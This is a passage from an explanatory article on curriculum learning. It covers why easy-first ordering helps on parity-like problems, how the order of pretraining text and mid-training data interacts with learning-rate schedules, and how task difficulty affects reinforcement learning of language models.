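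A more serious problem is that the two networks see different examples as well as a different order, since only the network with the curriculum gets biased examples. Sorting balanced examples wouldn't produce biased ones, because the chance that a balanced example has five or fewer of its 100 inputs at −1 is about 6 in 10^23. Cornacchia and Mossel acknowledge that their method needs someone to supply labelled examples with any bias on request, whereas developers usually have a fixed collection of data.

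Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) dealt with this in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* by giving both networks the same mixture of sparse and dense examples. Sparse examples are like the biased ones, with nearly all the inputs at the same value. They proved that for some mixtures and large enough parities, a network with one hidden layer can learn the problem if it trains on the sparse examples first. No fully connected network can learn it from the shuffled mixture in the same number of steps, even if it is wider or deeper. The shuffled-data result applies to gradient descent with random noise added to each step. Unlike some earlier proofs, theirs doesn't rely on unusually large learning rates.

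The covariance formula suggests why a learner needs so many more examples when they are shuffled. If only one example in 100 is biased, the difference between relevant and irrelevant switches is 100 times smaller in the whole mixture than in the biased examples alone. Detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many examples. Only a hundredth of those are biased, so the learner goes through 100 times as many biased examples as it would if it saw them on their own.

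The theorem by Abbe and colleagues is about the number of steps, so a network that trains on shuffled data may still learn the task with more training. Lacking the biased examples in the earlier theorem is a bigger obstacle, because no realistic amount of extra training makes up for them when *k* is large.

Easy examples can also teach something irrelevant. Cornacchia and Mossel describe a problem where one group of switches controls the lamp when few switches are up, and a different group controls it otherwise. Training on examples with few switches up teaches the network about the first group. When training moves to balanced examples, the second group controls the lamp, so the early training doesn't help. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of phases, some problem of this kind remains impractical to learn. They suspect that gradually changing the share of switches that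 are up would help, but they haven't proved it.

### Why an early advantage can disappear

A network can also learn something useful from easy examples and then lose it. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), Saglietti and colleagues studied this with a *teacher-student* model, in which a student network learns to match the answers of a fixed teacher network. The model is simple enough that they could calculate the average course of learning exactly for networks with very many inputs. Only some of the inputs affect the answer, and the rest vary little in the easy examples and a lot in the hard ones.

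Easy-first order makes the student learn faster if it sees each example only once, but the advantage disappears if it can store the examples and keep training on them. The bowl-shaped loss shows how this can happen, because long training on the hard examples leads to the same minimum from any starting point.

Saglietti and colleagues found that the student can keep the advantage if something ties it to what it learned earlier. In the second phase, it minimises

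loss on the hard examples + (g/2) × |w − w_easy|²,

where *w_easy* is the set of weights it had at the end of the easy phase. The extra term works like a spring that pulls the weights back towards them, and *g* is the strength of the spring. For example, suppose that the best value for some weight is 1. The easy phase brings it to 0.9, but the hard examples contain so much irrelevant variation that training on them alone would end at 0.5. If the loss on the hard examples is (w − 0.5)²/2, the weight settles at

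(0.5 + 0.9g) / (1 + g).

It ends at 0.5 with no spring, 0.7 with g = 1, and 0.82 with g = 4. A very strong spring would stop the student from learning anything new in the second phase. With a spring of suitable strength, the curriculum greatly improved the student's performance on new examples.

This might partly explain why teachers care much more about order than AI developers do. A network can train on its whole dataset again in shuffled order, but a pupil can't repeat every lesson since the age of five, so the early lessons have to leave a good foundation. Some experiments may also have underestimated the benefit of curricula because they used training methods that erase it.

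### How common are problems like the lamp?

Parity is an extreme case, because each part of the input is useless until the learner has all the others. Most natural data give partial clues. The word "refund" makes an email more likely to be a complaint, and a network can start from that clue and refine its guess. Natural inputs are also rarely balanced or independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and some words are thousands of times more common than others.

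Even a problem that contains a parity can be easy if it contains the smaller steps too. Suppose that a network has to learn

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3,

where each *x* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. On its own, the last term is a parity with three relevant inputs and gives no clues. But *x1* also affects the sum directly, so the network can find it first, then the pair, and then all three. Cornacchia and Mossel cite proofs that this kind of staircase leads gradient descent to the complicated terms. The curriculum is in the problem itself, and nobody has to sort the examples.

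Language seems to work more like the staircase. Rohde and Plaut argue that when two distant words in a sentence depend on each other, the words in between usually carry some information about the link. In "the dogs that were barking all night are asleep", "were" shows that "dogs" is plural. For images, the photograph experiments give indirect evidence. Starting with the hard pictures didn't hurt performance in long training, as it should have if recognising ordinary pictures depended on many parity-like patterns that only easy examples reveal.

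Order may still help with some images. Cornacchia and Mossel suggest that a network might learn what a traffic light looks like more easily from pictures with a plain background, because fewer of the pixels vary. They hope to sort real pictures this way but haven't tested it.

The clearest examples of parity-like structure are things people designed. On a combination lock, getting three of the four digits right looks the same as getting none right, and encryption is meant to remove partial clues. A long calculation can have the same structure if one slip changes the answer and the learner sees only the final result. Textbooks usually avoid this problem by showing the steps in between. It is harder to avoid in reinforcement learning, where a network may get no reward until it has completed a long series of actions correctly.

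## Does the order of the text matter when a large language model is pretrained?

Developers usually pretrain large language models on text in random order. The models train on most of it only once or a few times, so starting with easy examples might help them more than it helped networks that trained on the same photographs many times.

Researchers have tried two ways of ordering the text. One is to sort a fixed collection from easy to hard, as a school orders its lessons. The other is to start with ordinary web pages and save the best data, such as mathematics and code, for last, which developers already do in mid-training. This second method resembles a curriculum, but the last data need not be harder than the rest.

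### Sorting the same text from easy to hard

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens each. They cut a public collection of text called the Pile into pieces of 2,048 tokens and used the same pieces in every run, so only the order changed. They compared random order with three others, each sorted from low to high by one score:

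- age of acquisition, the average age at which people learn the words in the piece
- word frequency, which puts pieces full of rare words first
- verb variation, the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs

All three orders ran roughly from easy to hard, as measured by the loss of trained models. Loss was higher on pieces with higher scores, with correlations of 0.62 for age of acquisition, 0.73 for frequency and 0.76 for verb variation. The frequency order started with pieces that contained rare words, but many of these were code, which is easy for a model to predict.

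Elgaar and Amiri compared how training progressed in each run by calculating 14 statistics of the weights at many points. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a series of measurements into a few recurring states. The language models went through the same sequence of states whatever the order of the text, which only changed how long they spent in each. This analysis used the runs with 14 million weights and allowed just five states, so it could have missed finer differences.

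Sorting did help the smallest models late in training. The last layer of a language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and in a small model it has too few dimensions to represent all the patterns in language. With random order, this layer deteriorated late in training in models of up to 160 million weights, and their loss rose after falling for most of the run. The sorted orders largely prevented this. They also gave models of up to 70 million weights a lower gradient noise scale, meaning that gradients varied less relative to their average. The differences were much smaller at 410 million weights. At 1 billion weights, Elgaar and Amiri compared only verb variation with random order and found no sign of a lasting advantage.

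Results on grammar tests were mixed. Sorting by verb variation raised the 31-million-weight model's accuracy on one type of question from 55.5% to 74.2%, but slightly lowered it for the 410-million-weight model. Sorting by frequency cut accuracy on phrases like "at least" and "at most" by 14 percentage points on average. Sorting by age of acquisition, the closest of the three to the order in which children learn words, made no consistent difference.

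Elgaar and Amiri also trained a model with 31 million weights on the reversed verb-variation order. It was less accurate for most of training and lost the late advantage that the easy-first order had given, so the direction of sorting matters, at least in this case. But the last layer still deteriorated much less than with random order, which suggests that some of the added stability comes from sorting in either direction.

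Sorting the text also changes when the model reads each source. In the frequency order, much of the code came early, medical abstracts came near the middle, and many ordinary web pages came late. The model might have benefited from reading similar documents together, or from finishing on text that resembled the tests. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source to separate these effects from the effect of difficulty. Some of the texts that scored as hardest were also strange. The frequency order ended with pages of repeated letters, and the verb-variation order ended with lists of Spanish verbs and their translations.

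### Why easy-first order looks better in short runs

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results. They trained over 200 models with up to 3 billion weights, but their main experiments used a model with 0.5 billion weights and 10 billion tokens. They measured the difficulty of a text in six ways: how well it compresses, how varied its vocabulary is, how readable it is, how long it is, how many tokens it uses per word, and how poorly another language model predicts it.

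Strict sorting by five of the six measures beat random order for about the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then narrowed, and most of the models finished level with the random baseline or slightly ahead. Sorting by variety of vocabulary did best. Its top score was 1.8% higher than the baseline's and came after 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by how well another model predicts the text did well at first and badly later, perhaps because the least predictable texts include a lot of rubbish.

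Some measures of difficulty worked better when Zhang and colleagues divided the text into ten levels and shuffled it within each level. With compression as the measure, the model matched the baseline's best score in 39.5% fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues report savings of 18% to 45% overall, though the 45% is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. If these savings are real, ordinary training needs about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much computation to reach a similar score.

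They may be partly luck. Zhang and colleagues ran about 30 combinations of order and difficulty measure once each, so some were bound to look good by chance, as with the photographs. The early advantage is more convincing because it appeared with most of the measures.

Another experiment ordered the text from easy to hard ten times, once in every billion tokens. When difficulty was measured by compression, this order beat random order throughout training, and its best score was 2.2% higher. Ordering by text length also gave a consistent gain, but ordering by the other four measures did not. The model returned to easy text every billion tokens instead of following one long course from basic to advanced, so a need for early foundations is unlikely to explain these gains.

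Zhang and colleagues also used a curriculum as a warm-up and then continued training in random order. This improved scores by up to 3.5%, which is some evidence that starting with a curriculum can have a lasting effect.

The length of the training runs could explain much of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues found gains early in training, and these were already shrinking at 10 billion tokens. Elgaar and Amiri trained for 30 times as long, which gives a model trained on shuffled text plenty of time to catch up. They found benefits only late in training, and their four orders looked similar at 10 to 60 billion tokens. So easy-first order may speed up early learning, while sorting also protects very small models from a late breakdown.

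Neither effect is likely to matter much for the largest models. A model with 14 million weights trained on 300 billion tokens gets over 21,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 37 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The two studies also used different difficulty measures and learning-rate schedules, so training length may not explain their disagreement.

### Saving the best data for last

Good mathematics, textbooks and carefully checked code are scarce, so developers want to use them when they will have the most effect. In the one-weight network that guesses "sat" or "ran", recent examples count for more, which suggests saving the best text for the end of training. For example, the open model OLMo 2 13B received its highest-quality data mix only in the last 5.7% of training.

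But developers also lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Luo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that this conflicts with saving the best data for last. Zhu, Wang and colleagues explain in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) that the model then gets its best data when each token changes the weights least.

Suppose that a tenth of the tokens in a run are mathematics, and that the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero. The schedule makes a big difference to the size of the steps that the model takes on the mathematics:

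| When the model reads the mathematics | When the learning rate falls | Average learning rate on the mathematics, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10% of the run, nothing else | Throughout the run | 5% |
| Last 20%, half mathematics | Throughout the run | 10% |
| Evenly throughout the run | Throughout the run | 50% |
| Last 10%, nothing else | During the last 10% | 50% |
| Last 10%, nothing else | During the last 4% | 80% |

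Developers need to lower the learning rate by the end of training because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, and large steps let these errors keep pushing the weights around. Smaller steps average out the errors. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 610 million weights on about 49 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on about 122 billion tokens with a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

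### How the learning rate can reverse the best order

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) tested this conflict in more than 250 runs. One model with 630 million weights had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematics. Within each comparison, the total amount of training and the amount of mathematics stayed the same, and only the timing changed.

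The model could be trained on all the mathematics in one block at the end, or start earlier on a mixture of mathematics and web text, which is a form of replay. If mathematics makes up 10% of the text in this phase, for example, a half-and-half mixture has to start when 20% of the phase remains.

When the learning rate fell throughout this phase, introducing the mathematics earlier, in a mixture, gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, a final block of pure mathematics did best. This reversal occurred with all three amounts of mathematics. It also occurred in a 2.99-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Researchers who tested only one learning-rate schedule could therefore have recommended the wrong order.

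The researchers kept the data order fixed and varied when the learning rate started to fall. In all 19 comparisons, the best time was well after the mathematics entered training. After an abrupt switch to mathematics, the smaller model did best when the learning rate fell only during the last 40% of the remaining training. With a 10% budget, that means training on about 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics at the full learning rate and another 0.8 billion as the rate falls. The larger model did best when the rate fell only during the last 20%, whether the new material was mathematics or computer code.

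They also tried raising the share of mathematics gradually. A part of the network called the router chooses which other parts, called experts, process each token. In the larger model, an abrupt change of data made the router overuse some experts for a while, and the gradual increase avoided this.

The study includes a theory of why the best order changes. The theory divides the features a model learns into three sets: those shared by mathematics and web text, those found only in mathematics, and those found only in web text. With a constant learning rate, the total effect of the mathematics is the same wherever it goes. Putting it last is best, because those steps can then correct the errors that built up earlier in the features found only in mathematics. With a falling learning rate, earlier mathematics gets larger steps, and this can outweigh the benefit of coming last. For example, if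 the learning rate falls linearly by 90%, a theorem in the study shows that putting all the mathematics in one block at the end is not the best order whenever mathematics makes up less than about 59% of the data. Under some further assumptions, the best order then starts with only web text, mixes in more and more mathematics, and ends with only mathematics.

These experiments measured how well the models predicted mathematical text, not how well they solved problems. The *Index SLM Technical Report* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili gives some evidence from benchmarks. They compared a learning rate that fell throughout training with one that stayed constant until the last 10%, each with and without extra curated data in that last 10%. The constant rate with curated data gave the best average score, 38.10. With the falling rate, the curated data made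 the score slightly worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model needs time to adapt to new data and that the small steps at the end don't allow it. With only four runs, the slight drop could be chance, but the pattern agrees with the larger study.

A developer can change the batch size instead of the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues propose cutting the batch size when the curated data arrive, keeping it low for a while, and raising it again near the end. Smaller batches allow more steps on the same tokens, and the larger ones at the end average out the noise. They tested this on a model with 15 billion weights, using 108 billion tokens of mid-training. Its average score was 1.70 points higher than with a learning rate that stays constant and then falls, and 2.98 points higher than with one that falls along a cosine curve. But training takes longer because the extra steps run in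 sequence. This delay is easier to accept in mid-training, which uses much less data than pretraining.

### Which parts of training have the most effect?

In their work on falling learning rates, Bergsma and colleagues use a formula that shows how much each step contributes to the final model. Most developers train language models with a method called AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The final weights are then a weighted average of all the updates, in which update *i* counts in proportion to

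r_i × s × (1 − r_(i+1) × s) × (1 − r_(i+2) × s) × … × (1 − r_T × s).

Here *r_i* is the learning rate at step *i*, *s* is the strength of the shrinking, and *T* is the last step. The first part, r_i × s, gives more influence to steps with a higher learning rate. Each remaining factor reduces that influence a little, so older updates fade as training continues.

For example, suppose a run has 100,000 steps, *s* is 0.1, and the learning rate falls steadily from 0.001 to zero. The most influential updates come about 32,000 steps before the end. An update 1,000 steps before the end has about a nineteenth as much influence, because the learning rate is so low by then. The first updates have even less, because almost all of their effect has faded by the end of the run.

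The real peak comes somewhat later than the formula suggests, because old updates also become less useful as the rest of the network changes. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found a way to locate this peak. They take a finished model, go back through its training batches in order, and calculate its loss on each one. Plotting these losses gives a *training re-evaluation curve*, which is lowest for the batches the model has retained best.

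To see whether the low point is also the best place for valuable data, they trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, a tenth of which came from a mix with a lot of code. They divided training into ten equal parts and trained ten models, each with the mix in a different part, and repeated this for three learning-rate schedules. For each schedule, the model that performed best on code was the one that had read the mix where the curve was lowest.

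One of the schedules cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the cut, while the steps were still large. The end of training had looked ideal because the loss on new text fell quickly after the cut.

Bergsma and colleagues use their curve to explain a puzzling result from Meta. Extra training on grade-school mathematics problems helped Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model but not its 405-billion-weight model. The larger model got this data during the last 40 million tokens of training, while the learning rate was falling to zero. At 16 million tokens per batch, that was only about three tiny steps, so the model had little chance to learn from the problems. It may also have had less to gain from them.

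Developers can predict the shape of the curve from the training settings, so they don't need to train a model twice. In one test, a model with 3.9 billion weights that had already trained on 900 billion tokens was trained on another 18 billion. Putting 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich data in the middle of this extra phase worked better than putting it at the end, at all three learning rates tested. The differences were small, though, and at the highest learning rate even the better placement left the model worse than it was before the extra phase.

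### Is this the same as building on foundations?

The simplest explanation for most of the results here is that a model retains data best when it sees the data late enough not to forget it but early enough that training updates are still large. A more complex possibility is that mid-training builds on earlier training as algebra builds on arithmetic. Web text could supply the language and general knowledge that a model needs to understand a proof.

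The re-evaluation curve is strong evidence for this. Bergsma and colleagues measured it on batches drawn at random from the same mix, so later batches were no more advanced than earlier ones, yet the model retained some much better than others. The curve also predicted where to put the code. If code worked better late mainly because the model had already learned the foundations, the end should have been the best place for it under every schedule, because that is when the model knows the most.

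The theories support the same conclusion, since neither contains any prerequisites, yet each explains why late placement can be best. In the October 2026 study's theory, knowing the features of web text doesn't make mathematical features any easier to learn. Zhu and colleagues treat good data simply as data with less noise. In one case they analyse, the timing of the good data makes no difference, provided that the developer adjusts the batch size correctly.

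This doesn't rule out foundations as a smaller effect on top of the others. The models in the October 2026 study had already been trained on at least tens of billions of tokens of web text before getting any of the special data, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen without that preparation.

The gains from better ordering are also modest. At best, Zhang and colleagues' curricula cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.8, and only in fairly short runs. Bergsma and colleagues saved more by lowering the learning rate to zero instead of a tenth of its peak, which let their 610-million-weight model reach a better loss with 2.5 times less data. Both savings are tiny compared with the difference in how much data networks and people learn from. The studies of late data mostly report their gains in loss or benchmark points, which are hard to convert into computation.

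Benchmark scores can also be misleading, because a small amount of late data that resembles the test can raise them a lot. When Li and colleagues at Bilibili used instructions and answers for 7% of the data in the final phase, their model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.75 to 51.21. The comparison model wasn't trained on this data, so the gain doesn't show that the data had to come last.

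### Do models learn skills in a fixed order anyway?

Models might not need a curriculum if they already learn things in a sensible order from shuffled text. Elgaar and Amiri's finding that all four orders led to the same sequence of phases fits this idea. It also agrees with PolyPythias, a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues, which found that small language models of the same design go through consistent phases even when they start from different random weights. Those models started to pick up information about language between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and made most of their benchmark progress between 10,000 and 100,000.

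These phases are too broad to show that a model learns one skill before another. The researchers identified them from statistics of the weights, and two models could go through the same phases while learning arithmetic and grammar in opposite orders. Even a fixed order of skills wouldn't prove that later skills depend on earlier ones. A model might learn to add before it learns to multiply just because addition is more common in its training data.

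Abilities can also appear suddenly without any change in the mix of training data. For the first trillion tokens, the Bilibili model scored about 26 on MMLU, barely better than guessing among four answers. Over the next 200 billion tokens, its score rose to about 33, with the same data mix and no drop in the learning rate. Li and colleagues can't explain the jump. The model might have needed to learn something else first, or it might only have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

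To test whether basic material is a true prerequisite for an advanced skill, researchers would have to remove that material and see whether the model can still learn the skill. They would also have to present the advanced material at the same point in training and with the same step sizes, or recency effects would distort the result. Elgaar and Amiri did not remove any material, since every model in their study eventually read the same text.

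Even if such prerequisites exist, shuffled text usually satisfies them. It contains both arithmetic and algebra from the first batch to the last, so a model can start to learn the algebra once it has learned enough arithmetic. Some of the early algebra is wasted, but the model sees plenty more later. Shuffling works less well for very rare material, because the model may see the only explanation of a proof before it can learn from it.

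## Does reinforcement learning need tasks in graded order?

In pretraining, a language model can learn from even the hardest page, because the page supplies every correct next token. In reinforcement learning, the model has only the scores of its own attempts, and if every attempt fails, the scores don't show what would have worked better. The order of tasks could therefore matter far more in reinforcement learning than the order of text does in pretraining.

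### Why rare success stops learning

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right half of the time, and a program checks only the final answer. The model gets all ten steps right with probability 0.5^10, or once in 1,024 attempts. With 20 steps, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if it practises a single step, half of its attempts succeed.

The chance of finishing the task rises quickly as the model gets better at each step. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the ten-step task 35% of the time. Doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so a model that solves half of its five-step tasks should solve a quarter of similar ten-step ones.

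Many developers train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an *advantage* of

A = (r − m) / s,

where *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

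A group of *G* attempts is therefore informative only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Informative groups of 16 | Attempts per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 108 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 108 |

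At a success rate of one in a thousand, training takes a lot of computation but is still possible, because a developer can often run thousands of attempts. At one in a billion, running enough attempts is no longer realistic.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty are the most useful

Informative groups are only part of the reason to avoid extremes. Take the one-weight network again, but let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) be its chance of success at a task. The gradient of the success rate is

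p × (1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.001, it is about 250 times smaller. The factor p is small when the network rarely succeeds, and 1 − p is small when there is little left to improve.

Now suppose that a task has *L* steps, all of which depend on the same weight, and that *q* is the chance of getting one step right. The network succeeds with probability q^L, and the gradient becomes

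L × q^L × (1 − q).

For ten steps, this peaks when q is 10/11, or about 91%. The network then completes the whole task 39% of the time. For very long tasks, the success rate at the peak is about 37%. So in this simple model, the most useful tasks are those the network solves roughly a third to a half of the time.

Real gradients are also noisy. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, derived a limit on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared size of the average gradient divided by its variance. For *N* attempts at one task, with a success rate below 25% or above 75%, the ratio is less than

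4 × N × p × (1 − p).

With 24 attempts at a success rate of 0.001, it can't exceed 0.1, while at a success rate of 0.2 the limit is about 15. More attempts raise the limit, but the computation required rises just as fast. Zhang and colleagues point out that the success rate therefore limits how useful computation on a nearly impossible task can be. The formula shows that very easy and very hard tasks are an inefficient use of computation, but it doesn't show that every task of medium difficulty teaches something useful.

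### Do the easy tasks have to come first?

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on a task it never solved at the start. The model received a list of connections that formed a star with ten arms of ten points each, and had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

They tried ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods meant to help when rewards are rare, and all four stayed at zero. Two of the three score each step of an attempt by whether it improves the chance of finishing. One of these estimates that chance by having the model continue from each step, and since the model failed from every point, no step looked better than any other.

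The model did learn the task when Prakash and Buvanesh made half of the training set smaller stars, with five arms of five points. They didn't change the algorithm or put the small stars first. But some easy tasks didn't help, because they taught the model habits that don't work on a large star. With stars that had only two arms, it learned to check two arms and then answer. With arms of only two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list. Mixing all four types in equal shares also worked, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which easy tasks will help.

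A random mixture of tasks can work because hard tasks have little effect on the weights as long as every attempt at them fails. The failed attempts waste computation, but the model can still learn from the easy tasks in the same batch. Once it occasionally solves a hard task, it starts to learn from that one too. The model therefore learns from easy tasks before hard ones, even though nobody has sorted them.

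Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved that this happens in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model already knew how to do each step, had to learn to combine steps in the right order, and was rewarded only for the final result. It learned short tasks but made almost no progress when trained only on long ones. When trained on a mixture of lengths, it could learn the long tasks if the gaps between lengths were small enough. Large gaps caused long periods without visible progress, followed by sudden jumps.

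They saw the same pattern in small experiments. Training on a mixture of tasks with 5, 15 and 45 steps led to fairly steady progress, while a mixture with 5 and 35 steps led to a long plateau on the harder task. This may be because, by the squaring rule, a model that solves half of its 5-step tasks should solve 12.5% of the 15-step ones but only 0.8% of the 35-step ones. In their model, the gap is even wider, because finding the right information for each step is harder in a longer problem.

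Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, directly compared different orders of training problems, using both reinforcement learning and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates worked solutions. The problems were artificial arithmetic questions and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, so the researchers knew how much reasoning each one required. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights on the easier levels and tested them on both easier and harder ones. With the same number of gradient steps, no order was consistently better than random sampling.

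For example, one experiment used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic problems of one to five steps. The model's accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5% to 60% with random order and to 63% with easy-first order. But it could already solve 95% of the one-step problems and 39% of the five-step ones before this training, so success was never rare. The experiment shows that sorting tasks by difficulty adds little when the mixture already contains tasks the model can do, but it didn't test mixtures without such tasks.

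### Selecting tasks during training

Even when a random mixture works, many attempts may be wasted. Zhang and colleagues had two models attempt each of 1,000 mathematics problems 50 times. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, failed every attempt on 34% of the problems, and the larger, with 7 billion, did so on 25.8%. The models might have solved some of these problems with more attempts, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem fails 50 times in a row 36% of the time.

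Their method, SPEED, typically makes four to eight attempts at each problem and drops the problem from that batch if all of them succeed or all fail. For the remaining problems, it makes more attempts, for a total of 24 each. As the model improves, the selection changes to include problems that were once too hard. Training used reinforcement learning throughout, and the model with 7 billion weights reached 45% on new problems in 3.6 hours instead of 13.5. Across all the comparisons, SPEED was 1.1 to 6.1 times faster, averaging 3.3. These figures are provisional, because in September 2025 Zhang and colleagues added a notice that they were investigating an issue in the paper and that its results might change.

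*GanitLLM* (2026), a study of Bengali mathematics, also found that sorting problems by difficulty sped up training but didn't make models more accurate. After supervised fine-tuning, models trained with GRPO on either sorted or shuffled problems. A model with 4 billion weights scored 76.8% on one test with sorted problems and 77.6% with shuffled ones, but reached its best result after 600 steps rather than 2,300 when the problems were sorted. Across three model sizes, sorting made training 3.8 to 5.6 times faster.

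The tasks that give the clearest signal might not produce the best final model. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using grade-school mathematics problems and groups of eight. They ran each method three times:

| Training problems | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
| Sorted once, from easy to hard | 65.2% |
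| Always 3 to 5 correct out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Increasing difficulty, up to 2 to 4 correct | 65.9% |
| Increasing difficulty, up to 1 to 3 correct | 64.1% |

Increasing the difficulty helped up to a point, but the best and worst scores differ by less than two percentage points. For the first three methods, Li and colleagues reported the highest test score at any point in training, which overstates their performance. They used a separate set of problems to choose the stopping point for the fourth, so its small advantage may be real.

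They also found that the difficulty of problems changed a great deal during ordinary GRPO training. Of 270 problems that started in the middle range of difficulty, only 56 were still there at the end. An order fixed before training soon stops matching how difficult the problems are for the model, though sorting them once still gave the second-best result.

Developers can make a task's rules gradually stricter, as well as making its content gradually harder. In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach Qwen-2.5-7B to reason in fewer tokens. One version of the model had a target length of 87 tokens throughout training, while another started with a target of 256, which shrank to 87. The version with the shrinking target got 86.2% of grade-school math problems right, compared with 82.7% for the fixed target, with answers of about the same length. On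 a set of 500 competition problems, which they used for both training and testing, it scored 43.4%, compared with 38.8% for the fixed target.

Sparse reward is one possible explanation. The model received a separate reward for length, which fell to zero for answers more than twice as long as the target. Before training, it used about 258 tokens per grade-school problem. An answer of that length got no length reward when the target was 87, so the model had little guidance about how to shorten it. With a target of 256, the same answer got nearly the full reward, and each reduction in the target then required only a modest change.

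### Why supervised fine-tuning gives different results

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions shows the model the correct token at every step, so the model doesn't have to find a correct answer by chance before it can learn. Easy-first order should therefore matter less than in reinforcement learning, and the experiments don't consistently show that it helps.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 mathematics problems and their solutions. When they sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9% on grade-school problems with the hardest first, compared with 62.5% in random order and 60.4% with the easiest first. On a harder test, it did best with the easiest first, at 21.9%. But Mistral 7B scored lower on the harder test with every order based on problem difficulty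 than with random order. Each test had 512 problems, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, looked for the reason that the best order varies. Their main experiments also used supervised fine-tuning. They measured how much training on one level of difficulty helps another with

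(g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i),

where *g_i* and *g_j* are the gradients for levels *i* and *j*. The dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. For example, suppose that a network has two weights, and that the gradient is (1, 0) for easy problems and (0.5, 1) for hard ones. The ratio for the effect of hard practice on easy problems is 0.5. A small step on hard problems therefore reduces the loss on easy ones half as much as a step on easy problems would. A negative ratio means that hard practice makes the model worse at easy problems.

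They compared three schedules on a model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Task | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Artificial mathematics problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles continued to help with the easier ones, so the model could finish on hard puzzles without losing much. For mathematics and programming, this benefit was much weaker, and replaying other levels worked better. When Ding and Ye used the ratio to decide how much of each level to include, the scores rose to 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%. A good schedule seems to depend on what the model needs to learn first and, as in mid-training, on what it would otherwise forget.

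### Curricula that arise without a teacher

In *self-play*, a program plays against an equally strong copy of itself and wins about half of its games. Both sides improve together, so the difficulty stays moderate without anyone adjusting it. AlphaZero learned board games this way. In OpenAI's 2019 work with a robot hand, software made the simulated conditions more varied whenever the hand performed well under the existing ones.

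Prakash and Buvanesh describe several studies that have since applied similar ideas to language models. In a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, copies of a model played a language game against each other, and training on the results improved the model's reasoning. In a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues, a model has to keep its correct answers when a critic tries to mislead it. In Self-Questioning Language Models, also from 2025, a model writes its own tasks and its own ways to check the answers.

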